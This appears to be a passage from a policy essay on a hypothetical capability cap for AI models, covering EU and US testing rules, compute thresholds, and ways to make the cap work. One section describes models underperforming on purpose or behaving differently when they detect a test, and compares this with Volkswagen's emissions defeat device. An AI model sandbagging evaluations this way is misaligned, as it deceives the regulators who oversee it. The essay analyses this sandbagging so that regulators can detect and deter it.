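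The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, contains the most complete rules on who does the testing. The Commission may test a model itself or appoint outside experts. To judge whether the experts are independent, it considers shared ownership and any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It can demand the same access as the provider's employees, including access to the model's weights.

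American states have weaker checks. Illinois is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which sets no maximum ability. In California, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). None of these checks would reliably reveal that a model's true score was 134.

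### Secret questions and a fair hearing

When an examiner tests a commercial model, the questions normally pass through the developer's computers. The European Commission may therefore order the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Examiners with a copy of the weights could also run the test on their own machines.

Suppose the model scores 133 and the developer objects. The developer may suspect an ambiguous question, a mistake in the answer key, or a badly configured tool. Its experts can check for the first two only by reading the questions, but the developer can then train its next model on those questions.

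The EU's rules offer a compromise. Before the Commission fines a provider, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and the documents they cite, and may black out confidential parts of them. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the unredacted file if they promise not to pass anything on. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

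This would work fairly well for a cap, but it has two weaknesses. First, the right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, and a bank of test questions might count as internal. The outside experts would then have to dispute a score without seeing the questions the model had answered. Second, experts who do see the questions may later go to work for the developer. For three years after the investigation ends, they must report such a move and confirm that they no longer have access to the file, but they may still remember the questions. A regulator should therefore retire any questions it has shown to a developer's experts.

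These rules apply to administrative fines. In a criminal trial, the defendant would have a stronger claim to see the evidence, and prosecutors might have to choose between revealing the test questions and dropping the charge.

### Updates and fine-tuning

Suppose the model passes at 126, and the developer then updates it every month, adding one point each time. Under a rule that requires a new test only when a single update adds at least 3 points, the model would reach 131 after five months without being retested. A rule that counted the total gain since the last version officials tested would require a new test in the third month, at 129. California leaves this choice to large developers, who write their own criteria for when they have substantially modified a model.

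Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. If the developer has published the weights, a user could raise the score from 126 to 131 at home. The clause would then make that user the offender, but the violation might be hard to detect. Examiners could estimate this risk before release by fine-tuning the model themselves, within a fixed budget, and applying the limit to the new score. They would have to guess how much money and skill users will have, and both will probably increase after the release.

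### Why a low score proves little

A developer under a cap benefits from a low score. Low scores are much easier to fake than high ones because any model can get a question wrong, but a model can't solve problems beyond its ability unless it has seen the answers. Models can also underperform or behave differently when they detect a test.

When developers make systems score low on purpose, low scores become less reliable evidence than high scores. Suppose developers submit 200 systems, of which 100 are truly over the limit, and the test classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. If the developers of 50 of the systems over the limit then make them score low, and the test remains as accurate for the rest, only about 62 percent of the systems that score under the limit are truly under it, while about 82 percent of those that score over the limit are truly over it.

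| | All developers honest | 50 systems made to score low |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that score under the limit | 100 | 145 |
| Of these, truly over it | 10 (10%) | 55 (38%) |
| Systems that score over the limit | 100 | 55 |
| Of these, truly over it | 90 (90%) | 45 (82%) |

A high score is still good evidence after the cheating, but more than a third of the systems that pass are now illegal. Cheating therefore does the most damage to the reliability of a pass, which is the result the cap relies on to allow a release.

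### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Regulators have already dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds while the steering wheel stays still. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected that pattern and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

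The official test did not detect this. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them around California and beyond. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed near or below the limit, which showed that the instruments worked and that a diesel car could comply.

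Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that fixed little. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. In an earlier settlement, it had agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

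The case shows that regulators should measure a product in ordinary use as well as in the test. The researchers could compare the laboratory and motorway figures directly because both measured nitrogen oxides. This is harder with AI, because nobody can measure a model's IQ while it is answering customers' questions. Officials could notice that a model with a score of 105 completes more office projects than rivals with scores of 128, but its developer could reply that the model has uneven abilities. That might be true, since models' abilities are very uneven even when nobody is cheating.

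Proving intent would also be harder. Volkswagen's engineers had written software to detect the test, and investigators could find it. A model's low score may result from millions of small changes to its weights, with no comparable code to use as evidence. Still, a cap could copy American emissions law, which bans "defeat devices" as such. Prosecutors would then have to show only that a developer had made a model score below its ability, not what the model's true IQ was.

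### What enacted laws measure instead

Four laws in force or due to take effect in January 2027 single out the most advanced AI models, and all four use the amount of computation used in training as their first criterion.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other route | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Commission decision on capability or impact | Enforceable since August 2026 |
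| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | None | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | None | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

Illinois closely copied the other two states' definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A developer that crosses any of the four thresholds takes on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but may still release the model. In the three states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

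SB 53 shows why computation appeals to lawmakers as a legal measure. Every year a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer plans and pays for its computation in advance, and there are records of how many chips it used and for how long. A test score does worse on all three points, because it doesn't exist until after training, depends on dozens of choices about the test, and can't be checked without access to the model.

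The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard limit on computation in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, set at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second while a model is running. He admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A cap also needs rules for counting operations. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, notes that hardware performance can vary by a factor of ten or more with arithmetic precision and computer design, and suggests converting everything to 16-bit operations. SB 53 specifies only "integer or floating-point operations".

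Training computation is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that developers can distil a large model into a small one that inherits much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost, and that newer models do much of their computing while answering, after training. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026. All three state definitions now depend only on the 10²⁶ threshold, so they miss any model trained with less computation, however capable it is.

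The thresholds also cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In Europe, the drafters of the code of practice for such models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned in a statement on the EU AI Act website that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon be unsuitable. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 dozens of models were about to cross that threshold and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

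### Whether any regulator relies on capability scores

The EU's law does have a place for test scores. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials judge with tools that include benchmarks. More than 10²⁵ operations only create a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what it must consider:

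- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and its tools
- its reach in the EU market, which officials presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users
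- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no pass mark for any benchmark, gives no weights for combining the seven criteria, and doesn't mention human performance. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. The Sanders–Casar summary uses the same phrase to compare AI with people. Comparing models with other models avoids the need for a human norm group, but the standard rises as the best models improve. That suits a law that imposes extra duties on the most advanced models, but a cap defined this way would ban the best model even if it were harmless.

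No regulator appears to have designated or blocked a model because of its test scores. In February 2026 the Commission postponed work on the criteria for designating models, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. The office may therefore use test scores soon. One study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining many benchmarks statistically into one measure of capability.

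In California, capability scores can already have indirect legal effects. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow their own published rules. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, but one that promised extra security for any model scoring above 60 percent on a hacking test would have to provide it.

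### Possible repairs

Secret questions that change with every test would make memorised answers useless, but they would be expensive. Suppose a regulator has 2,000 questions, uses 50 in each test and then retires them. If it tests 20 models a year, twice each, it will run out in one year. Examiners would also have to try every new question on people first to preserve the human standard. Secrecy would not prevent deliberately low scores, because a developer can make a model bad at a whole type of puzzle without knowing which puzzles the examiner will use.

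Evaluators who work inside the company would help more with that. They could compare the version that staff use every day with the one submitted for testing, and read the results of the company's own tests before anyone knew which results would matter. The European AI Office has organised a workshop on this kind of embedded evaluation, and the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would depend on the company's engineers to explain what they were looking at, and might come to share the company's views. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk, but some expertise would be lost.

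A legislature could also treat scores as evidence that either side may rebut, as clause 13(3) of the British draft does. The EU's compute threshold is similar, since a developer above it can argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. For a cap, only a high score should create a presumption. A score above 130 would block release unless the developer proved that something had inflated it, but a score below 130 would not prove that the system was under the limit. This is because a developer trying to evade a cap would cheat by lowering the score, which makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one. The rule would also give honest developers less certainty, because officials could still stop a model that had passed.

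A legal duty to be honest about test results would make cheating riskier. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A cap could go further and require developers to hand over every test result, so that they couldn't report only the lowest score from ten sittings. The penalties would need to be large enough to matter to a large company. California's maximum is $1 million, and in Illinois fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU can fine a company 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Prosecutors would also need insiders willing to report violations, and all three states protect or require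 some form of whistleblowing.

Using several measures together makes a false low score harder to hide. A developer would have to lower a model's results on puzzles, programming and office work by plausible amounts, and explain why so much computation had produced so little capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the EU, proposes combining capability measures with separate tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks.

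The legislature would still have to decide how many limits a system must exceed before it is illegal. Suppose there are five tests, each of which wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless systems, and their errors are independent. If exceeding any one limit is enough, the law will catch 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, of harmless systems. That may be acceptable for opening an investigation but is far too many for a ban. If a system has to exceed all five limits, the law will catch almost no harmless systems, but a developer can keep a dangerous one on the market by making it score below the limit on a single test.
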